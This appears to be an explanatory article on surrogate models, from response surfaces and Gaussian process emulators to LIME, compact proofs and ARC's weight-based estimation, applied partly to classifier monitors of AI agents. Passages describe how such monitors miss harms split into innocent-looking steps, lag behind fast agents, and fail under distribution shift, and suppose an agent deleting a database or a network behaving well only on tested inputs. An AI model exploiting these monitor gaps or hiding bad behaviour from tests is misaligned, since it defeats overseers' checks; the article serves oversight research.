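# Fast approximate models of complex AI systems, and how their errors affect decisions

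## What a surrogate model is

A surrogate model is a simpler, faster model that people use instead of a system that is too slow, expensive or opaque to examine in full. Engineers have long used surrogates, which they also call metamodels, emulators or response surfaces, in place of lengthy computer simulations. People who oversee AI systems now rely on small models to predict or judge the behaviour of much larger ones, because nobody has time to examine the larger model every time. A surrogate's answers differ to some degree from those a full examination would give, and some of those differences change people's decisions.

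The target system f is the complex system whose behaviour someone wants to predict or judge, and f(x) is its output on input x. The full evaluation is the slow, resource-intensive procedure whose result is treated as correct. The surrogate g gives a quick answer, g(x), on the same input.

*Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) gives the flow of air over an airplane wing as an example of a physical phenomenon that engineers simulate. The programs that do this solve large numbers of differential equations, and a single run, as Schonlau and Welch note, may take several hours or more. Here f is the program, a full evaluation is one run of it, x is a list of numbers describing the wing, and f(x) might be the drag. Suppose a run takes five hours and a designer wants to compare 2,000 wings. Running the program on all of them would take 10,000 hours, well over a year on one machine. The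 designer can instead run it on 100 wings, which takes about three weeks, fit a formula g to the 100 results, and use g to estimate the drag of the other 1,900 in a moment.

Another example involves an AI agent, a program built on a large neural network that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by editing files and running commands. A security expert can decide whether an action was harmful by reading it in context. If each reading takes five minutes and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, reviewing them all would occupy more than a hundred experts full time. So the operator has experts label a few thousand actions, fits a small classifier to the labels, and uses it to give every new action a score between 0 and 1. This surrogate approximates the expert's review of the agent, not the agent itself, so g(x) should be compared with the expert's verdict. The wing example does not require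 this distinction, because running the target system and evaluating it in full are the same thing there.

### From chemical yields to computer programs

Surrogate modeling began with real experiments. Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, founded what became response surface methodology, which Box later described as a first attempt to adapt statistics to investigations that were dynamic rather than static. The typical problem was a chemical manufacturing process whose yield depends on settings such as reaction time and concentration. Box (1957) pictured the yield as the height of a mound, drawn with contour lines. Trying every setting is impractical, so the experimenter tries a few, fits a simple polynomial to the results, moves uphill on the fitted surface and repeats. Box and Hunter, in *Multi-Factor Experimental Designs for Exploring Response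 Surfaces*, assumed only that a polynomial represents the true function adequately within a limited region of immediate interest, and made no claim about its accuracy outside that region.

In the 1970s, the subject of the experiments became a computer program. Robert Blanning introduced the word "metamodel", meaning a model of a model. In *A Comment on Blanning's "Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis"*, Kleijnen (1975) proposed using linear regression as the metamodel. The aim was to measure how strongly an output, such as the mean waiting time in a queue, responds to inputs such as the number of service stations.

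Unlike chemical experiments, many programs return exactly the same output whenever they run on the same input. The usual statistical account of error describes experimental noise, which these programs don't have. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) instead treats the program's output as one realization of a random process. The uncertainty is then about what the program would return on untried inputs, and the fitted predictor comes with an estimate of its own error at each of them. Gaussian process emulators, still the standard surrogates for simulations, work this way.

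Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with a different gap. A perfect surrogate of the airflow program would still be wrong about the wing wherever the program is wrong about the wing. Their method adjusts a program's unknown parameters to physical observations, and it also tries to correct for the mismatch that remains at even the best-fitting parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated it with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk. Statisticians commonly write the idea as

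observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the program's output with its parameters set to θ, ε is measurement error, and δ is the discrepancy between program and reality. The agent example has a discrepancy of its own, since experts misjudge some actions. A classifier that agreed with the expert every time would reproduce the expert's mistakes as well. "Correct" in the definition of a full evaluation is therefore a convention, though one that is hard to do without.

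### Three sources of error

Barton (2020), in *Tutorial*, fits surrogates to a simulated queue that is small enough to check by hand. Customers arrive at random, on average one per unit of time, and a single server serves them. The input s is the mean service time, and the output is the average wait before service begins. Barton ran three simulations of 5,000 customers at each of six values of s, then fitted a straight line, −44.19 + 61.42s, and a quadratic, 269.9 − 708.3s + 466.5s². Queueing theory gives the exact long-run average wait for this queue, s²/(1 − s), so both surrogates can be compared with the true values, including at two values of s outside the fitted range.

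| Mean service time s | Exact wait | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (outside) | 0.5 | −13.5 | 32.4 |
| 0.70 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.85 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 (outside) | 98.0 | 16.6 | 25.9 |

The line fails because its form is too simple. It has one slope, but the true wait rises more and more steeply as s approaches 1, so the line is too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. At s = 0.70 it predicts a negative wait. More simulation would not help, because even a least-squares line through the six exact waits, which contain no randomness, is 4.5 too low at s = 0.95 and negative at s = 0.70.

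A surrogate fitted to too few cases can be inaccurate even when its form is right. Suppose an analyst knows that the wait has the form a·s²/(1 − s) but doesn't know that a is 1. In the analyst's only run, at s = 0.95, customers happened to wait 22 units on average, compared with a long-run average of 18.05. The fitted a is then 1.22, and predictions at every service time are 22 per cent too high. More runs reduce this error, but slowly. The random scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Barton estimates that evening out the scatter in the queue data would take about 120 additional runs at s = 0.95 alone. Replacing a form that is too simple with a more flexible curve makes the shortage worse, because fitting the curve takes more cases. When Barton adds a cubic term, the curve comes closer to the simulated waits overall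 but slopes downward over part of the range, although slower service cannot shorten a queue.

The two outside rows of the table show how the surrogates perform on cases unlike those used to fit them. At s = 0.99 customers wait 98 units, and both surrogates miss by more than 70. At s = 0.50 the quadratic is much further from the truth than the other surrogate, even though it fits much better inside the range. The usual way to check a surrogate is to leave some cases out of the fitting and compare its predictions for them with the known answers. This can expose a form that is too simple or a fit based on too little data, but it can't detect errors outside the fitted range unless the left-out cases lie there too. Machine-learning researchers call the difference between the inputs used for fitting and the inputs met in use a distribution shift.

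All of this also applies to the classifier that stands in for the expert. If it scores one action at a time, it may be unable to represent a harm that consists of five steps that each look innocent. If its examples include only thirty harmful actions, it may learn incidental features of those thirty. And if all its examples come from an agent that writes software, there is little evidence to support its scores for an agent that handles a company's payments.

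### Average, worst-case and ranking error

How good the quadratic is depends on what it is used for. It is a better surrogate than the line by both average and worst error. Over the six fitted settings, its average absolute error is 1.0 unit of waiting time, compared with 2.5 for the line, and its worst error is 2.2, compared with 3.9.

The quadratic ranks the settings less accurately than the line does. The line and the true wait both rise throughout, so the line ranks all six settings correctly despite its large errors. The quadratic wrongly predicts a longer wait at 0.70 than at 0.75 or 0.80. A manager who used it to choose the setting with the shortest wait would pick 0.75 and get a wait of 2.25, when 0.70 would have given 1.63. The difference, 0.62, is the regret of the choice, which is the value lost by acting on the surrogate instead of the full evaluation. Barton similarly warns against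 taking a surrogate fitted for screening (finding out which inputs matter) and using it for prediction or, worse, for optimization.

The worst-case error is the hardest of these quantities to know, because the largest error among the tested cases is only a lower bound. Near s = 0.92, between the tested settings, the quadratic is off by about 2.5, more than at any of the six tested settings. One can find such a point by scanning the whole range when there is a single input, but no one can scan every possible page of text or sequence of commands. For inputs like these, a reported "worst case" is usually the worst that someone happened to try.

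### Networks, scores and alarms

The target systems of most interest here are neural networks. Barton describes a neural network as a composition of simple nonlinear functions, each of which takes a linear combination of the outputs of the functions before it. For example, one of these units might receive the numbers 0.5 and 2, multiply them by 3 and −0.4, and add the products to get 0.7. It then passes on this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and after training they ordinarily stay fixed. The numbers that the units pass on are the activations, which change with every input. A surrogate can use these activations. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations and predicts a property of the input or of the network's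 later behaviour.

A model's training distribution is the population of inputs that its training examples come from, including how often each kind of input occurs. A surrogate's training distribution may differ from the target system's.

An operator turns a classifier's scores into alarms by setting a threshold and flagging every action that scores above it. The classifier's detection rate (the share of harmful cases flagged) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) both depend on that threshold. Suppose that 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are harmful, which makes the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) 1 per cent. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 harmful actions and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its detection rate is 80 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5,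 the same classifier might flag 95 of the harmful actions and 990 of the harmless ones, which raises the two rates to 95 and 10 per cent.

If 1 action in 100 is harmful, a classifier that calls every action harmless is wrong only 1% of the time but misses all of the harm. Halving every score would make the scores inaccurate as probability estimates, but an operator who also halved the threshold would flag exactly the same actions. The usefulness of this sort of alarm therefore depends mostly on whether harmful actions score higher than harmless ones.

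### Cost, delay and accuracy

The textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* says a good surrogate for a simulation should give reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, be able to reproduce the known runs exactly when the program is deterministic, be usable wherever the program is, and be much faster to fit and use than the program. Speed is the easiest of these to overlook, but the others are pointless without it. To show how much time a surrogate can save, the chapter treats a known formula for the weight of a light aircraft's wing, with nine inputs, as if it were a slow program. Examining every pair of inputs on a fine grid would take 360,000 runs, or 100 hours even at one second a run. For the pair the chapter plots, a surrogate fitted to 1,000 well-spread runs produced a picture visually identical to the one drawn from 10,000 direct runs, and it could do the same for the other pairs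 without any more runs.

A trade-off this favourable requires a smooth function with few inputs. In general, building a surrogate means trading cost, delay and accuracy against one another. Running the program more times, or having experts label more actions, improves accuracy but costs money, most of it spent before the surrogate goes into use. A larger classifier that reads the agent's whole history may judge better than one that reads only the latest command, but it costs more per action and takes longer to answer. Adding machines can reduce some of that delay, but not where one step of a calculation has to wait for another.

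How much each of the three matters depends on the decision. The wing designer loses almost nothing if the formula takes a minute per wing instead of a millisecond, and would gladly accept the delay for a better estimate of drag. But if an agent issues a command every second, it will have issued about sixty more by the time a one-minute verdict arrives. If the command being judged deleted a database, even an accurate verdict would come too late to prevent the deletion.

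## What a full inspection of a learned system would take

Inspecting the full code and inputs instead of using a surrogate is harder than it seems for an AI agent, though it is often a good idea for a conventional program. Suppose the agent described above has deleted a database, and an investigator wants to collect everything that determined the delete command.

### What determined the command

The program around the model is the easiest part to inspect. It is a loop that sends text to a language model, finds the command in the reply, runs it, adds the result to the text and starts again. A programmer can read its few thousand lines in a day or two, but will learn almost nothing from them about why the model replied with a delete command.

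A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, and a person reading one weight a second would need more than 3,000 years to read them all. Reading them would not help much, because a single weight means nothing apart from the calculations it is used in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

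The investigator also needs the inputs. The prompt includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the transcript so far. The transcript includes tool results, which are the files, web pages and command outputs that the agent received. These come from outside the system, and by the next day a web page may have changed or a database may be gone, so the investigator depends on what the operator logged.

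Even the complete prompt does not determine which command the model produces. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. If "delete" has a probability of 3 per cent at the point where the command is chosen, the same prompt leads to a deletion about 3 times in 100. The program makes these draws using a pseudorandom generator. One starting number, the random seed, determines the generator's whole sequence, so the investigator needs the seed too.

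The last item is the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. One forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) contains billions of additions, and different chips and programs group them differently.

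### Replaying the run

With all of this, the investigator can run the agent again and get the same command. The rerun takes as much computation as the original. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 200 billion per token for this model, so a session of a million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations each time. Because the tokens are already recorded, the investigator can process many at once instead of one at a time, which makes the rerun faster but saves little arithmetic.

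Exact agreement is also hard to get from an ordinary commercial service. Providers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. The same prompt can therefore yield slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied, even if the program always takes the most probable token. The two runs then continue from different texts and can become very different. An operator can force a fixed order of addition, but this generally slows the service.

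Even a perfect replay gives f(x) only for the input x that occurred. It would take another run to find out whether the agent would have deleted the database if the user had worded the request differently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The replay also only reproduces the command, so an expert still has to judge whether it was harmful.

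### What theory forbids

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, is the usual objection to reasoning from the code instead of doing all these runs. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete the database. Suppose such a checker existed. Given any program P, a programmer could write a new program that first runs P, sealed off from the database, and then deletes the database. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes. The programmer could therefore use the checker to determine, for every P, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

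Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass, which performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes. Its input has a maximum length and comes from a finite vocabulary, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice there are too many, at least 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The theorem is more relevant to an agent, which runs the model in a loop, can write notes to files and read them back, and can run programs. A question about what the agent will ever do therefore includes questions about what those programs will ever do. If nothing limits the agent's steps or storage, the theorem applies. Any real agent has a limit on both, so the question is decidable, but only by a search that nobody could finish.

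For programs with a time limit, the time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) implies that no general method can predict the result of every long computation in far fewer steps than the computation takes. Suppose a predictor could give the yes-or-no output of every program that finishes within t steps, using far fewer than t steps itself. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite of the prediction. That program would finish within t steps, and the predictor would be wrong about it.

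Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is hard to check neural networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the units described earlier that turn negative sums into zero. The problem is to decide whether any input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits, such as a forbidden one. This is easy once we fix which units are on and which are off, because the network is then a linear formula. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a claimed answer is quick to check, and that a method that is fast on every network could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly, though nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

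These results concern methods that have to work on every program or every network, so they don't show that a particular network lacks a good shortcut. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer at once. *Reluplex* itself presents a solver that proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The theorems also concern exact answers, while a surrogate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. To find out whether a given agent has an accurate predictor that takes little compute, people have to look for one.

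### Short proofs about a small transformer

One way to inspect a network is to work out how it produces its answers, then use that knowledge to avoid running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights and set out to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

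There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. The network's average accuracy across them is 99.92 per cent. To improve on brute force, Gross and colleagues first established how the network works. It contains one attention head, a component that computes a weighted average over the four input positions. The weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of one in the number, so the largest number dominates the average. The head then copies the dominant number to the output.

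This account allows a shorter proof. Because attention takes an average, the network must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. Each simpler sequence has at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last in the row and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. A still shorter proof groups all the possible third numbers that lie well below the largest, instead of checking every triple, and counts the whole group as failures if the network might get any of them wrong. Some variants also replace the table of attention scores with its largest component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next, and allow for the largest error that the rest could cause.

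| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the percentage proved by less than five points. The next step cuts the arithmetic by a further factor of 16 but lowers the percentage by 25 points. The variants that approximated the attention scores or other parts of the network proved even less, from 67.5 per cent down to almost nothing, and did not reduce the arithmetic much further for a network of this size.

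All of these figures describe the same networks, which are right 99.9 per cent of the time. The bounds fall because a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the account leaves unexplained. This can make a bound much lower than it needs to be, as the correction in the table's last row shows. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The sum is z, so it never falls below 0. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, a total of −10, even though y can't be 0 and 10 at once. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first removes the error, and in the real proof a correction of this kind doubles the bound.

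Some errors could not be fixed this way. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each of which can be approximated well by a single component. Gross and colleagues could not explain why the small errors in these approximations don't build up when the matrices are multiplied, so their proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where many more components are multiplied together.

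Among proofs of the same length that used the one-component approximation, bounds were tighter for the copies whose attention scores were close to a single component. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic account of a network, because a better account gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The method is also limited as a tool for oversight because it needs a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "harmful command".

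### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest seeking estimates that are good in typical cases instead of guarantees that hold in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, works on such estimates. It wants to use a network's weights to calculate its average output over a distribution of inputs, without running the network on samples. If the last step of the calculation is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophic output.

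Sampling is the baseline for other estimation methods. As with the simulated queue, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, N. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, has no more error than sampling and takes no more time than N runs, up to a constant factor. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

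ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which it has not managed to define formally. Informally, this means the estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known cases and keeping the original estimate for the rest, until someone supplied a structural reason why the others should be 1 too. ARC wants this rule because a network could behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on others, though the rule seems perverse for estimating an ordinary average.

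In 2025 ARC reported solutions for several random problems, such as estimating what share of directions lies on the chosen side of many randomly placed planes. The main result came from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), whose method beat sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights were random, so the networks had not learned anything.

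The starting point can be calculated by hand. The unit from the earlier example has multipliers 3 and −0.4. If its two inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0, variance 3² + 0.4² = 9.16, and standard deviation σ of about 3.03. The average output of a ReLU applied to this sum is σ/√(2π), or about 1.21. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 31,000 runs for a standard error of 0.01.

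Deeper layers are harder because the ReLU outputs are no longer normal, and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore carry forward a list of cumulants, which are summary numbers for a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from it. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and uses the weights to calculate each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, from those of the layer before. At the last layer it returns the mean.

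In wide networks, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. At K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose units compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs.

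At width 256, the best versions matched sampling's error with about a thousandth of the arithmetic in networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth in networks with four. Their advantage was even greater for rare outputs. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

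In mid-2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem of depth to outsiders in a contest with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the final layer, within a limit on arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), a participant's unofficial summary of the first phase written with help from a language model, describes results on networks 32 layers deep. Sampling did best, in a refined form that spreads the inputs evenly over all directions. The strongest new method based on weights alone had roughly half the error of ARC's fourth-order algorithm and used about 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still about eight times that of the refined sampling. One team calculated averages from the weights as far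 as the ninth layer and used them to correct the sampled result, which reduced the mean squared error by 17.6 per cent. The contestants measured these differences in their own tests, and the organisers planned to rank the entries by a later run on fresh networks.

Training is a more serious problem than depth. In a random network, the low-order cumulants carry most of the information. ARC explains that in a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter much more, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with a single wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. It expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder even with random weights. Given enough steps and memory, such networks can carry out any computation, so they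 raise the same difficulty that makes an agent harder to analyze than a single forward pass.

Some networks may also be impossible to understand from their finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own views, concludes that analysing the weights alone would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC instead aims to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. How to do this is still an open problem, and the same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

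## Surrogates fitted to a system's inputs and outputs

To build most surrogates, the analyst runs the target system on some inputs, records the outputs and fits g to the pairs, as Barton did with the queue. This method does not use the system's code or weights, so it works even on a system that nobody understands, or on a commercial model whose weights are secret, provided the analyst can run it.

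The analyst first chooses the input values for each run of the system. A full grid is rarely practical, since ten values for each of nine inputs make a billion combinations. A common alternative, Latin hypercube sampling, divides the range of every input into as many slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice. With a hundred runs, every input takes a hundred different values.

The analyst also has to decide which numbers will describe an input, because g can't respond to anything the description leaves out. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) wanted to test the part of a driverless car that plans its movements. The planner depends on a detector, a network that finds other vehicles in laser scans. Simulating the scans and running the detector on them was slow, so they replaced both steps with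 a small network that receives a few numbers about each vehicle in the simulated scene, such as its position, speed, size and how much of it is hidden. The small network outputs the probability that the detector would notice the vehicle, and a distribution for where the detector would place it. This cut the computing time by a factor of 20. But the surrogate only processes vehicles that are in the scene, one at a time, so it can't reproduce the false detections that real detectors sometimes make. Tests with this surrogate would therefore miss a planner that brakes dangerously when the detector reports a vehicle that isn't there.

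After the runs, the analyst fits g to some of them and tests it on the rest. Because a language model's answers to the same input can vary, the analyst may run each input several times. All runs of an input should then go in either the fitting set or the test set, or the test will include inputs used to fit g. Finally, the analyst adds runs where g's predictions are most uncertain and refits it, which requires a surrogate that provides uncertainty estimates.

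### Gaussian process emulators

A Gaussian process emulator starts from an assumption about the target system's output before any runs. At each input, the output is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and outputs at nearby inputs are correlated. With a single input, a common choice for the covariance is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After n runs with outputs y, the emulator's prediction at a new input x has mean m(x) and variance s²(x):

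m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ1)

s²(x) = τ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so y − μ1 lists how far each run's output was from μ. The vector k(x) holds the covariances between the new input and each of the n runs. The matrix K holds the covariances among the runs, and its inverse reduces the weight of runs that largely repeat one another. Multiplying k(x)ᵀ by K⁻¹ gives one weight per run. In the second formula, τ² is the uncertainty before any runs, and the subtracted term is how much the runs reduce it.

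Suppose a wing designer varies only the sweep angle and assumes μ = 10, τ² = 4 and ℓ = 10°. Two runs give a drag of 12 at 0° and 9 at 20°. At 10°, each run gets a weight of 0.53, so the predicted drag is 10 + 0.53 × 2 − 0.53 × 1, or about 10.5. The variance is 4 − 2.59 = 1.41, so the standard deviation is about 1.2. At 0°, the emulator predicts exactly 12, with no uncertainty. At 50°, far from both runs, its prediction is almost the starting assumption, a drag of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the designer cares about angles from 0° to 20°, the next run should be at 10°, where the variance is greatest.

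The formula for the variance does not include the outputs y, so the designer can calculate how much a run would reduce the uncertainty before doing it. But the variance at 10° would also be the same if the two drags had been 12 and 900. Analysts usually estimate μ, τ and ℓ from the runs, which helps, but a few runs may not reveal a sudden change between them. If the airflow behaves differently near 10° and the true drag there is 16, the prediction is wrong by 4.6 of its own standard deviations.

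The variance therefore measures uncertainty assuming the covariance function is right. It does not include the discrepancy δ between the program and reality, the effect of inputs omitted from the description, or any change in the target system since the runs. If the system's output is random, the analyst has to add the variance of that randomness to the diagonal of K.

These emulators suit simulations better than language models. Inverting K takes a number of operations proportional to n³, so ten times as many runs need a thousand times the arithmetic. The method also needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Two prompts that differ only by the word "not" are close by most measures but may call for opposite answers.

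### Imitating a network with a line or a tree

People also fit surrogates to networks to interpret the networks. A linear surrogate has one coefficient per input feature, which gives the direction and size of that feature's effect. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain amount, and gives an output at the end of each branch. It can represent features that matter only in combination, which a linear surrogate can't. But Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that trees are very sensitive to small changes in the data, since a different test near the top changes everything below it. They can also grow too large for anyone to follow.

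The usual measure of such an imitation is its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the target system's on a stated set of inputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the fidelity of the best linear surrogate with a linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The numerator is the average squared difference between the network f and the line g, and the denominator is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the line reproduces the network exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

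Eshbaugh first trained a network on noisy values of y = x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in y, but its linearity score was −0.01. The reason is that x·sin(x) has the same value at x and −x, so any upward slope on one side cancels a downward slope on the other, and the best line is flat. (The exact best line can't score below 0, but a line fitted to a sample can do slightly worse than that on fresh cases.)

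A line can still describe such a function near a single point. At x = 1 the slope of x·sin(x) is about 1.4, and at x = 3 it is about −2.8. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, extends this idea to networks with many inputs. To explain a network's output on one input, LIME creates many variations of that input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight, and presents the largest coefficients as the explanation. The explanation depends on how LIME draws the variations and how it measures closeness. Páez cites findings that repeating the sampling can change a local explanation, and that someone can deliberately build a model that misleads LIME.

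High fidelity has a different limitation, which Eshbaugh demonstrated on a dataset of medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate had a linearity score of 0.92, so it was a close imitation of the network. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the actual costs:

| Model | Share of variance in actual costs accounted for |
|---|---|
| Network | 87% |
| Line fitted directly to the costs | 78% |
| Line fitted to imitate the network | 67% |

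The network outperforms the ordinary linear model by 9 points. The surrogate's score of 0.92 leaves 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, and that could account for nearly all of the advantage. A linear surrogate may therefore reproduce most of a network's behaviour without capturing anything that makes the network better than a linear model.

The further drop from 78 to 67 per cent is harder to explain. If both lines were exact least-squares fits on the same large sample, they could differ only by the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. That part would have to make up 11 of the network's 13 points of error, so adding that linear function to the network's predictions would raise its accuracy from 87 to 98 per cent. This seems unlikely, so details of the fitting or a small test sample probably explain some of the drop.

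Eshbaugh trained a network and its surrogate to predict California house prices, using districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network within that range and in the richest tenth, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. Within the range, the surrogate's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth it was 0.086 smaller, because the network itself predicted prices poorly there.

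Whether a surrogate should copy a system's mistakes depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how a lender's network treats applicants needs a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes. An analyst who wants to know which applicants will repay should compare the surrogate with actual repayments, because a surrogate that closely matches the network may still predict repayment poorly.

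### Standing in for a population of agents

Researchers also simulate markets, epidemics and public opinion with populations of agents, each driven by a language model. These simulations call the model so often that surrogates are attractive. But a surrogate's outputs in these simulations affect its later inputs, so tests on a fixed set of inputs can miss important errors.

In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay. A run with 17 agents and 100 steps takes 1,700 calls. The description was either a six-number summary or one of two histograms. Both histograms listed the same shares of agents in 24 sectors but labelled the sectors differently. Ezaki and colleagues fitted a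 separate surrogate for each type of description to predict the probabilities of the three actions.

All three surrogates met preset criteria on artificial arrangements of agents that were not used in the fitting. Ezaki and colleagues then checked whether the fitting data covered the arrangements that real populations of agents reach. For one histogram surrogate, none of the 36 arrangements they examined had adequate coverage. For the other, every arrangement had an exact match in the data, but the language model's responses at matching or similar arrangements were often inconsistent, and only 5.3 per cent of arrangements with 16 other agents passed. The surrogate's inputs may have left out something that mattered, the response estimates may have been noisy, or the provider may have changed the model between measurements. Ezaki and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations, and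 they stopped work on both histogram surrogates without trying them in a simulation.

On 30 arrangements recorded from population runs, the surrogate for the six-number summary gave staying an average probability of 13 per cent, although the language model never stayed. The language model mostly stayed when the others formed two exactly balanced, opposite groups, but it moved when the balance was off by as little as 2 per cent. The surrogate probably blurred this sharp change by averaging over similar arrangements, much as the wing emulator would.

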